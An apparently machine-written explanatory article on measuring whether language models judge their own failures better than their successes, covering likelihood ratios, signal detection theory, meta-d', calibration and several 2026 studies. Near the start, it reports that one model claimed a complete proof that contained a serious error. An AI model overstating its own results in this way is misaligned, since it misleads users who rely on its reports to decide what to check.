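# Are language models more trustworthy when predicting their own failure than their success?

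## What counts as a trustworthy prediction of failure or success

A language model can mark its answer as correct, warn that it is probably wrong, or predict that a task is beyond it. Psychologists who study self-assessment in people distinguish the type-1 task, such as answering a question or proving a theorem, from the type-2 task of judging whether one did it correctly. A success report is any signal from a model that its answer or attempt is or will be right, and a failure report is any signal that it is or will be wrong. Users rely on both to decide which answers to accept and which to check, but one kind of report may deserve more trust than the other.

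In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research mathematics problems with no published solutions, and about 30 mathematicians refereed the write-ups without knowing which system had produced them. One system, ProofCouncil, was built by an academic team and coordinates calls to existing models, mainly GPT-5.5 Pro. Its write-up for a metric geometry problem stated clearly that the main result remained unproved, and the referees rejected it. For a matroid problem, ProofCouncil offered a proof, but the referees found a major gap because the proof relied on a supposedly published result that does not appear in the literature. ProofCouncil also offered a proof for a problem on stochastic partial differential equations, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working alone on the same problem, claimed a complete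 and unconditional proof, but it contained a serious error that a non-expert would struggle to find.

In a tally of the referee summaries, admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. Five of the 39 write-ups conceded that they fell short, and the referees rejected all five. Of the other 34, only 17 received a passing grade. But because 22 of the 39 write-ups failed overall, five concessions scattered at random would all have landed on failures about one time in twenty. Three of the five concessions also came from Momus, a system whose developers reported faults that corrupted some runs and caused the surrounding software to insert disclaimers, so the model may not have written every concession. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro told it not to return until it had a complete proof, which left it little room to report failure. To separate the effect of self-knowledge from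 that of hard problems, one has to count all four combinations of report and outcome.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. It attaches a success report to a randomly chosen 80% of its answers and a failure report to the rest, regardless of which answers are right.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success report | a = 760 | b = 40 | 800 |
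| Failure report | c = 190 | d = 10 | 200 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The predictive value of a report is the share of such reports that turn out true. It comes from reading along a row:

$$\text{predictive value of success reports} = \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{760}{800} = 95\%$$

$$\text{predictive value of failure reports} = \frac{d}{c+d} = \frac{10}{200} = 5\%$$

The model cannot tell its successes from its failures, although these figures alone would suggest that it judges its successes very well and its failures very badly. Its success reports are right 95% of the time because 95% of its answers are right. If the same lottery produced the reports for a model that gets 50 questions right and 950 wrong, its success reports would be right 5% of the time and its failure reports 95% of the time.

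The likelihood ratio avoids this by comparing columns. It is the number of times more often a report occurs when it is true than when it is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio of success reports} = \frac{a/(a+c)}{b/(b+d)} = \frac{760/950}{40/50} = 1$$

$$\text{likelihood ratio of failure reports} = \frac{d/(b+d)}{c/(a+c)} = \frac{10/50}{190/950} = 1$$

A ratio of 1 means that the report carries no information. The denominator of the success ratio, b/(b+d), is the false-alarm rate, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) defines as the probability that the model says "yes" given that its answer was incorrect. Each column is divided by its own total, so the ratio doesn't depend on how many right and wrong answers the test contained.

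Multiplying the odds that an answer is right, before any report, by the likelihood ratio of a success report gives the odds after that report. The same works for the odds of a wrong answer and a failure report. Suppose the model's reports now reflect some self-knowledge instead of a lottery, and it issues success reports on 80% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 2 for success reports (0.8 over 0.4) and 3 for failure reports (0.6 over 0.2), so failure reports are more informative. These ratios stay the same however many answers are right, but the chance that a report is true changes. With 950 right answers out of 1,000, a success report is true 97% of the time and a failure report only 14% of the time. With 50 right answers, the figures are 10% and 98%.

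### Two real tables

The two measures can differ widely in real models. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, about 7,200 trivia questions. They then showed it each of its answers and asked it to reply Y if the answer was correct or N if it was not. The model had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It replied Y to 98% of its right answers and also to 68% of its wrong ones.

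In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After an audit, 87 conjectures remained, and the model solved 9. All 87 were predictions of success in the ordinary sense, but Khaitan and colleagues also split them at a stated chance of 75%. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures above that threshold and 5 of the 70 below it.

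| | Share right | Predictive value, success | Predictive value, failure | Likelihood ratio, success | Likelihood ratio, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, random reports | 95% | 95% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 75.5% | 82% | 84% | 1.4 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, conjectures | 10% | 24% | 93% | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Gemma's "N" is much more informative than its "Y", even though the two predictive values are almost equal. A "Y" raises the chance of a right answer only from 75.5% to 82%, while an "N" raises the chance of a wrong one from 24.5% to 84%. The likelihood ratios are more than ten times apart, though the 16 for "N" is approximate because it comes from rounded percentages. On the conjectures, each high rating carries more information than each low one, even though the low ratings were right 93% of the time and the high ones 24%, because predicting failure every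 time would already have been right 90% of the time. These ratios are rough because only nine conjectures were solved. If one of the four solved conjectures above the cutoff had gone unsolved and one more below it had been solved, the likelihood ratio for high ratings would drop from 2.7 to about 1.9.

Gemma's ratios don't yet establish that it recognizes its failures better than its successes. It predicts success on nearly every question, so its rare "N" falls on its most doubtful answers. A model that was equally good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but less ready to predict success, would produce a different pair of ratios. The same caution applies to the 75% cutoff, which could have been set elsewhere.

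A model's likelihood ratio depends on what kind of wrong answers a test contains, though not on how many. In a follow-up on 1,929 of the trivia questions, Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers. When Kumaran and colleagues substituted wrong answers written by another model, Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. It confirmed at least 97% of right answers in every condition. Ratios measured on easily spotted mistakes will therefore overstate how well a model judges its own answers if its own mistakes are plausible.

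### Five kinds of report

Much of the research on self-assessment in language models goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, who had models judge whether their own answers were true and trained them to predict which questions they could answer. Researchers now draw on five main signals:

- Token probability: the model computes a probability for each word or word fragment (token) that it writes, and researchers average the logarithms of these over the answer.
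- Stated confidence: the prompt asks for a number or a phrase, such as one of ten options running from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
- A yes/no check: the model receives the question with its own answer and outputs a verdict, as Gemma did.
- A prediction before the attempt: the model sees only the task and estimates its chance of success, as with the conjectures.
- Abstention: the model declines to answer for lack of knowledge or confidence.

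A graded signal, such as a probability, becomes a success or failure report once someone sets a threshold and treats everything above it as a claim of success. The signals are not interchangeable. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that token probability measures fluency, so it reflects how usual the wording is as well as how good the answer is. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probability did not help predict which ones the yes/no check would catch, whereas stated confidence predicted this fairly well. However, in an audit of a language model that runs on users' devices, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged about 99% and separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate themselves along several dimensions and found that, for most models, some rating other than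 confidence predicted failure better. Effort and ability were among the useful ratings.

Unlike the other signals, abstention leaves no answer to mark, so nobody can tell which column of the table the case belongs in. The remedy is to get a forced answer, which is the answer the model gives to the same question when it may not abstain. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), the model first answers without any mention of abstaining. It then sees its answer again and either commits to it or replaces it with "I don't know". Marking the first answer shows whether the abstention was warranted.

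A safety refusal differs from a prediction of failure, even when the wording is similar. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison does so because it classifies the request as harmful, and it may still be able to answer correctly. Counting refusals as predictions of failure would fill the bottom row of the table with cases unrelated to self-knowledge and make a cautious model look like a poor judge of its own ability.

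A missing answer may not mean that the model was unable to solve the problem. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one of the ten mathematics problems because of a series of server errors. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that the system would otherwise have received the top grade, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, on which it mainly relies, did so on that problem. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) excludes every attempt without a valid final answer before scoring the model's predictions.

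### Why calibration does not settle the question

The usual test of a confidence score is calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions to which it gives 80% confidence should be correct (Servajean and Servajean, 2026, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*). Calibration matters to anyone who reads the score as a probability, but it does not show whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The invented model that gets 950 questions out of 1,000 right could state 95% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its scores to find the 50 mistakes.

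Someone can also be very badly calibrated but separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Servajean and Servajean imagine a person who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. 99% is far too high for answers that are always wrong, but a reader who knew the habit could pick out every error.

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra partly achieved this on the conjectures. Its stated chances of success averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found 9. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. Yet in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the stated chances can help a mathematician choose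 which problems to spend effort on, but can't predict which ones the model will solve.

*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that when 13 models evaluated their own answers to four sets of questions, their mean confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct evaluations than for incorrect ones. In 21 of the 52 pairings of model and question set, mean confidence was higher for incorrect evaluations.

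Calibration has the same weakness as predictive values: it depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose the invented model with likelihood ratios of 2 and 3 gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. The answers it reports as successes are then right 97% of the time, and those it flags as failures are right 86% of the time. If it states those percentages as its confidence, it is calibrated. But on questions of which it gets only 50 in 1,000 right, the answers marked 97% are right about 10% of the time. The model is now wildly overconfident by any measure of calibration, although its reports separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before.

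## How signal detection separates bias from sensitivity

A likelihood ratio depends on both a model's self-knowledge and its readiness to claim success. Signal detection theory separates these by converting the two rates behind the ratio into one number for self-knowledge, called sensitivity, and another for readiness to claim success, called bias.

### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose a language model has some internal evidence that each of its answers is right. Right answers tend to have more of this evidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence in both groups is normally distributed with the same spread. The model reports success when the evidence exceeds a threshold and failure otherwise. The hit rate is the share of right answers above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers above it.

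Measure the evidence in standard deviations and put zero halfway between the averages of the two groups. If the averages lie a distance d' apart, right answers average +d'/2 and wrong answers −d'/2. With the threshold at c, the two rates satisfy

$$z(\text{hit rate}) = \frac{d'}{2} - c, \qquad z(\text{false-alarm rate}) = -\frac{d'}{2} - c$$

where z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the threshold:

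$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

The invented model reports success on 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25, its d' is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 and its c is −½(0.84 − 0.25), or about −0.29. The negative c means the model leans towards reporting success. A model with c = 0 would report success on wrong answers at the same rate as it reported failure on right ones.

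Real models can have the same d' and very different thresholds. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* tested three commercial models on trivia questions and asked them, in a separate conversation, whether they knew each answer. The rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and for mistaken "yes" and "no" replies.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
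| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 | −1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 | −0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 | −1.54 |

GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were equally good at distinguishing questions they could answer correctly from those they couldn't, but GPT 5.2 said "yes" much more readily. Ranking the models by how often their "yes" or "no" matched the outcome gives a quite different order from ranking them by d'. Gemini 3 Flash comes first, with 91% matching, although it has the lowest d'. It answered 93% of the questions correctly, so saying "yes" every time would have raised its score to 93%.

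A model has the same sensitivity, d', for failure reports as for success reports. It reports failure on every answer it doesn't accept, so it flags wrong answers at a rate of one minus the false-alarm rate and right answers at a rate of one minus the hit rate. Because z(1 − p) = −z(p), putting these rates into the formula gives the same d' as before. If failure reports carry more information than success reports, the cause has to be the position of the threshold or a difference in shape between the two distributions.

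### The type-2 ROC

Moving the threshold changes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but not d'. At c = −1.5, the invented model would report success on 98% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones. At c = 0.5 it would do so on 52% and 15%, and at c = 1.5 on 17% and 2%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic). If the reports carry no information, the curve is the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The better the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the further the curve bends towards the top left corner, where the model would report success on every right answer and no wrong ones.

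The area under the curve, AUROC2, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more evidence behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.78 for the invented model. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra scored 71% on pairs of solved and unsolved conjectures, which is an AUROC2 of 0.71.

Confidence ratings let researchers trace the curve without persuading a model to move its threshold. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain the procedure in *How to measure metacognition*. With ratings from 1 to 4, researchers count every rating above 1 as a success report, then every rating above 2, then every rating above 3. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve. A yes/no check gives only one point in total, and straight lines from it to the two corners enclose less area than the full curve. For the invented model, that area is 0.70 instead of 0.78. Coarse reports can therefore make a model look less sensitive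 than it is.

Cacioli uses two hypothetical models to show how AUROC2 and calibration can disagree. Model A states 90% confidence every time and gets 90% of its answers right. Model B gets 80% right, and states 95% confidence on its right answers and 60% on its wrong ones. The standard measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Model A's error is zero. Model B's 95% answers are always right and its 60% answers always wrong, so its error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 percentage points. Yet Model B has the higher AUROC2, at 1 compared with 0.5 for Model A.

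AUROC2 also assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, whereas d' assumes they are bell curves. That assumption fails in tasks with two possible answers because, as Fleming and Lau point out, if the evidence for the two options follows bell curves, the evidence for right and wrong answers can't. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, calculated the effect for an ideal observer with a fixed ability to do the task, varying only its thresholds. The d' for its confidence judgments was 0.40 with one set of thresholds and 0.95 with another, and neither set was extreme.

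Bell curves may fit better when questions are open-ended. They produce a straight line when the z values of the two rates are plotted against each other, and Cacioli's curves for token probability on trivia questions were almost perfectly straight. A yes/no check gives only one point, which can't show whether the line is straight, so the d' values of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash are best treated as approximate.

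### Allowing for how well the model does the task

AUROC2 usually rises when a task gets easier, even if the model makes no better use of its information when rating its confidence. *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) proposed a measure called meta-d' to correct for this.

It applies to tasks with two answers, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or from writing. The evidence runs from "clearly spoken" to "clearly written", and the observer answers "written" when it exceeds a threshold. The type-1 d' is the distance between the average evidence from spoken sentences and the average evidence from written ones. It is calculated with the same formula as before. The hit rate is the share of written sentences that the observer calls "written", and the false-alarm rate is the share of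 spoken sentences that the observer calls "written". An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence and is more confident the further the evidence is from the threshold in either direction.

*Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) works through a case in which the type-1 d' is 2, the threshold is neutral, and the observer reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the threshold. The observer is highly confident on 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. On a harder task, with a d' of 1, the same rule would give 45% and 22%. The observer uses all the available evidence in both cases, but the harder task provides less. If d' were zero, the observer's right answers would all be lucky guesses, and the evidence could not distinguish them from the wrong ones.

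Running this calculation backwards gives meta-d', the type-1 d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A program searches for the meta-d' and confidence thresholds that make those ratings most likely, while keeping the threshold between the two answers in the same relative position. Since meta-d' and d' are in the same units, dividing meta-d' by d' shows how efficiently the observer uses its evidence when rating confidence. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the evidence used for the answer, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of that evidence is missing from the ratings.

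Barrett and colleagues found that meta-d' barely changes when the thresholds change, unless some of the underlying rates are close to 0 or 1. However, Servajean and Servajean note that researchers have more recently questioned whether the ratio is fully independent of task performance and overall confidence.

### Three models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean measured meta-d' for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks. The models judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 texts in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

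| Task | Model | d' | meta-d' | Ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
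| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every ratio is below 1, so all three models lost some of their evidence between the answer and the rating. DeepSeek's ratio stayed between 0.65 and 0.71 on all three tasks, but its AUROC2 dropped from 0.80 on the first to 0.57 on the third. Judged by the ratio, it used its evidence about as well as before but had much less of it, although its self-assessment would appear to have collapsed if judged by AUROC2 alone. AUROC2 closely tracked d' across all nine combinations of model and task (a rank correlation of 0.9).

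The two measures can rank the same pair of results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Some of the very low AUROC2 values probably also reflect coarse ratings. The models used the whole scale only on the first task, and Mistral used roughly two of the five ratings on the others.

The best measure depends on the purpose. The ratio is useful for improving a model's self-assessment, because a low value means that the model isn't using some of the evidence it has. Deciding whether to believe a report requires AUROC2 or the two rates. DeepSeek's reports about missing words are nearly useless to a user, regardless of its ratio.

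### Why response-specific meta-d' does not settle the question

Maniscalco and Lau (2014) show how to calculate meta-d' separately for each of the two answers an observer can give. In a detection experiment, this would show whether people's confidence is a better guide to whether they are right after they say "present" than after they say "absent". At first glance, this variant also seems to offer a direct test of whether failure reports are better than success reports.

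But "present" and "absent" are answers to the type-1 task. Applied to sentences, the method would compare GPT-5's confidence after it answers "speech" with its confidence after it answers "writing". Both sets contain high and low ratings, so both contain success reports and failure reports. A difference between the sets might show that GPT-5 judges its own answers more accurately when it answers "speech", but it wouldn't show whether GPT-5's low ratings deserve more trust than its high ones.

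Even the narrower comparison is hard to interpret. Maniscalco and Lau simulated observers whose confidence tracked their accuracy better after one answer than after the other, and observers whose evidence merely varied more for one of the two stimuli. A model of either kind of observer could fit data from the other.

### Open-ended questions

Most questions that people ask language models don't have two fixed answers. A model that names the capital of a country isn't choosing between two kinds of stimulus, so type-1 d' has no obvious meaning. Some researchers get around this by treating right and wrong answers as the two stimuli. According to Cacioli, this defeats the purpose of the ratio of meta-d' to d', because both are then calculated from the same table of confidence against correctness, which keeps the ratio near 1 by construction. The remaining variation reflects differences in spread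 between the two distributions, not efficiency. Cacioli used the ratio in an earlier version of the paper and dropped it for this reason.

The replacement comes from information theory. Before seeing any confidence score, a person is uncertain whether an answer is right. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits: 1 bit if the model gets half its answers right, but only 0.29 if it gets 95% right, because the outcome is then easy to guess. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which the confidence score reduces this uncertainty. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes:

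$$\text{information ratio} = \frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The ratio ranges from 0, when confidence gives no information about correctness, to 1, when confidence is enough to tell with certainty whether an answer is correct. The formula does not assume bell-curve distributions and works for any number of possible answers. If the invented model with rates of 80% and 40% gets half its questions right, its yes/no reports remove about 12% of the uncertainty about whether its answers are correct.

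Cacioli applied the measure to four small open models, using token probability as the confidence score. Chance produces some apparent information in a finite sample, so Cacioli shuffled the scores among the answers 2,000 times and subtracted the apparent information that remained. Accuracy and AUROC2 in the table are for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Natural Questions is a second set of factual questions.

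| | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Information ratio, TriviaQA | Information ratio, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 48% | 0.85 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58% | 0.83 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56% | 0.79 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 63% | 0.76 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On TriviaQA, the best of the four scores removed 30% of the uncertainty and the worst removed 15%. Even an AUROC2 of 0.85 leaves most of the doubt about any particular answer. The more accurate models generally had less informative confidence on TriviaQA, and on Natural Questions accuracy was unrelated to how informative confidence was. Results also varied widely by subject. Gemma-2's ratio was 0.275 for pop culture and 0.079 for science and technology, which was the weakest subject for all four models.

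The new measure ranked the models exactly as AUROC2 did, so in this experiment it added little beyond a more interpretable scale. Dividing by entropy also doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. If the invented model got 95% of its questions right and kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, its information ratio would fall from 12% to 9%, but its d' would stay the same.

Token probability may also understate how well the models can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the probabilities that three of these models assigned to the answer key's correct answers and to their own wrong answers. In most conditions, the correct answers were no more probable. But they were clearly more probable than randomly chosen wrong answers, with a version of d' between 1.7 and 3.4. The models' probabilities therefore carried some information about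 which answers were right, but the fluency of their own mistakes hid it.

### The confidence scale affects the measurement

Researchers usually ask models that don't reveal token probabilities to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, did this with six models on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For each model, three values made up between 78% and 92% of all replies. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases, and its answers were right in only 79% of those.

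This clustering limits where users can set the threshold. Even the strictest threshold for predicted success from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a rating of 100, includes two thirds of its answers, and about one in five of those is wrong. Users can't narrow this group to a safer set with these ratings, because every answer in it has the same one. Lower ratings are rarer and still allow a choice of thresholds.

When Dai and Wang changed the scale, a range of 0 to 20 gave the highest ratio of meta-d' to d' for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. The ratio rose from 0.92 on the usual scale to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. These ratios are open to Cacioli's objection, since Dai and Wang calculate both measures from confidence and correctness. Their meta-d' is in effect an ordinary type-2 d' at a high cut-off. It also peaked on the 0–20 scale, rising from 1.84 to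 1.92 for GPT-5.2, so sensitivity may have improved slightly. But the fixed cut-off may also just divide the clusters of commonly chosen numbers differently on each scale.

Other changes to the scale did more damage. When it ran from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's figure fell from 1.84 to 1.38. The models' ratings clustered near the top of the new range, with 90% of Qwen3-30B's within about 3% of the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's replies fell well outside the permitted range. On a scale from 0 to 73, about three quarters of GPT-5.2's ratings were still multiples of five. Stated confidence therefore depends partly on which numbers a model tends to write, and comparing two models is safest when both have used the same scale.

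### Temperature is not a pure threshold control

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At low temperatures the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and at high temperatures it picks unlikely ones more often. Changing the temperature might therefore seem to make a model bolder or more cautious without affecting its sensitivity. In experiments on people, changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms has roughly this effect.

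In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli tested whether temperature moves only the threshold, using 168,000 answers from three models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. If it did, the area under the ROC curve should have stayed within 0.016 of its starting value, but it rose by between 0.071 and 0.146. For Llama-3-8B-Base on TriviaQA, the area rose from 0.75 to 0.86, while c, the measure of the threshold, rose from −2.51 to −1.43. Accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, so the model hadn't become more knowledgeable.

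The comparison with people fails because temperature changes the answers themselves. A person in a detection experiment sees the same stimulus whatever the rewards, and a pure threshold change only alters which answers in a fixed set are classed as successes or failures. At a higher temperature, the model writes different answers and gets more of them wrong. Many of the additional mistakes presumably contain improbable tokens, so they would be easy to separate from right answers by token probability.

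Cacioli's later analysis, which corrected grading errors, found a weaker effect on sensitivity. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the information ratio varied by less than 0.03 for three of the four models, and by 0.10 for Llama-3-8B-Base. Accuracy still fell for all four as the temperature rose, which a change of threshold alone could not cause.

Telling a model about the stakes can come closer to changing only its threshold. In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean warned the same three models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. With no warning, GPT-5's threshold on the missing-word task was −0.03. It moved to −1.43 when one answer was risky and to 0.77 when the other was, and both shifts made GPT-5 more reluctant to give the risky answer. In 23 of 27 comparisons across models and tasks, any change in d' was either not statistically significant or too uncertain to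 count as meaningful. The exceptions included GPT-5 on the missing-word task, where d' differed by about 40% between some of the prompts.

However, these thresholds divide one answer from another, and a threshold for claiming success may respond differently. Cacioli gave two instruction-tuned models a prompt that called for caution. They refused to answer 8% and 11% of the questions, but the threshold for their token probabilities moved by no more than 0.11. Their sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25, so the prompt weakened the separation between right and wrong answers more than it made the models cautious.

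## How the threshold for claiming success changes what each report is worth

Suppose two models have the same d', but one claims success more readily. It reports success on some answers that the other would report as failures. Those answers have relatively little support, so its success reports become weaker evidence, while its failure reports become stronger evidence because they are limited to its most doubtful answers.

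### The two ratios mirror each other

Let Φ be the reverse of z, so that it converts a position on the bell curve into the share of cases below it. If right and wrong answers have the same spread of evidence, the likelihood ratios are

$$\text{success} = \frac{\Phi(d'/2 - c)}{\Phi(-d'/2 - c)}, \qquad \text{failure} = \frac{\Phi(d'/2 + c)}{\Phi(-d'/2 + c)}$$

The two formulas differ only in the sign of c. A failure report from a model with its threshold at −1 is therefore exactly as informative as a success report from an equally sensitive model with its threshold at +1. At c = 0 the two ratios are equal.

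If x is the evidence for an answer, measured from the midpoint between the right and wrong groups, evidence at that level is e^(d'x) times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. When d' is 1.67, it is 5.3 times as common among right answers at x = 1, and 5.3 times as common among wrong answers at x = −1. A reader who sees only a success report learns only that x exceeds the threshold, so the ratio for the report is an average over everything above that point. Lowering the threshold adds weaker answers to the average and moves it towards 1. It also removes the mildest cases from the failure reports, so their ratio of wrong to right rises without limit as the threshold falls.

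Part of this result doesn't need bell curves at all. Write H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, and suppose that H is larger than F. The failure ratio, (1 − F)/(1 − H), exceeds the success ratio, H/F, exactly when

$$(H - F)(H + F - 1) > 0$$

This holds whenever H + F is greater than 1, meaning that the model accepts a larger share of its wrong answers than it flags of its right ones. The same condition makes c negative, so knowing which ratio in a two-by-two table is larger shows only which side of zero the threshold is on.

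### Gemma 3 27B at three thresholds

Gemma 3 27B accepted 98% of its right trivia answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives likelihood ratios of about 1.4 for "Y" and 16 for "N". The ratio for "N" is sensitive to rounding because its denominator, the share of right answers that Gemma flagged, is only 2%. Before rounding, the 98% could have been anywhere from 97.5% to 98.5%. Across that range, the number of right answers wrongly flagged falls from about 135 to about 80, out of roughly 5,460, and the ratio for "N" rises from about 13 to 21. The ratio for "Y" stays at about 1.4.

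The upper end of that range is more likely. Kumaran and colleagues report a d' of 1.67 and a c of −1.34, which imply that Gemma accepted 98.5% of its right answers and 69.3% of its wrong ones. They also report that Gemma flagged 540 of its 1,764 errors, so it accepted 69.4% of them, which is closer to 69% than to 68%. The ratio for "N" is then about 21. The table uses these figures for Gemma's actual threshold and keeps d' fixed for the other thresholds.

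| | c = −1.34 (actual) | c = 0 | c = +1.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 98.5% | 80% | 31% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 69% | 20% | 1.5% |
| Likelihood ratio, success | 1.4 | 4.0 | 21 |
| Likelihood ratio, failure | 21 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Predictive value, success | 81% | 92% | 98% |
| Predictive value, failure | 87% | 56% | 32% |

Gemma has the same self-knowledge in every column, but a reader who saw only the first might conclude that it recognizes its failures far better than its successes, and might conclude the opposite from the last. The second and third columns are predictions from the equal-spread assumption, because Kumaran and colleagues observed Gemma's yes/no check at only one threshold.

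Gemma's actual threshold is very low, at c = −1.34. An answer exactly at that threshold is about nine times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. Even given Gemma's high accuracy, such an answer has only about a 25% chance of being right, yet Gemma gives a "Y" to any answer even slightly above the threshold.

A model that is usually right can reasonably lean somewhat towards claiming success. Gemma's "Y" and "N" would match the outcome most often at a threshold of −ln(3.08)/d' = −0.67, where 3.08 is the odds that one of its answers is right. At that threshold, the ratio would be 2.1 for success reports and 8.6 for failure reports. So even if an accurate model judged itself as well as its evidence allowed, its failure reports would still have the higher ratio, as long as it treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad. On a set of questions that it mostly got wrong, the same rule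 would give a positive threshold, and its success reports would have the higher ratio.

### Real cases on both sides of zero

The following cases run from the most ready to claim success to the most cautious. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller open model, on trivia, and Gemma on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it, though they analysed only the neutral cases in detail. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models check their own reasoning. Across all checks, the models flagged 75.7% of wrong responses and accepted 74.9% of right ones. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra rated the conjectures before trying to resolve them, and they are split here at a stated chance of 75%.

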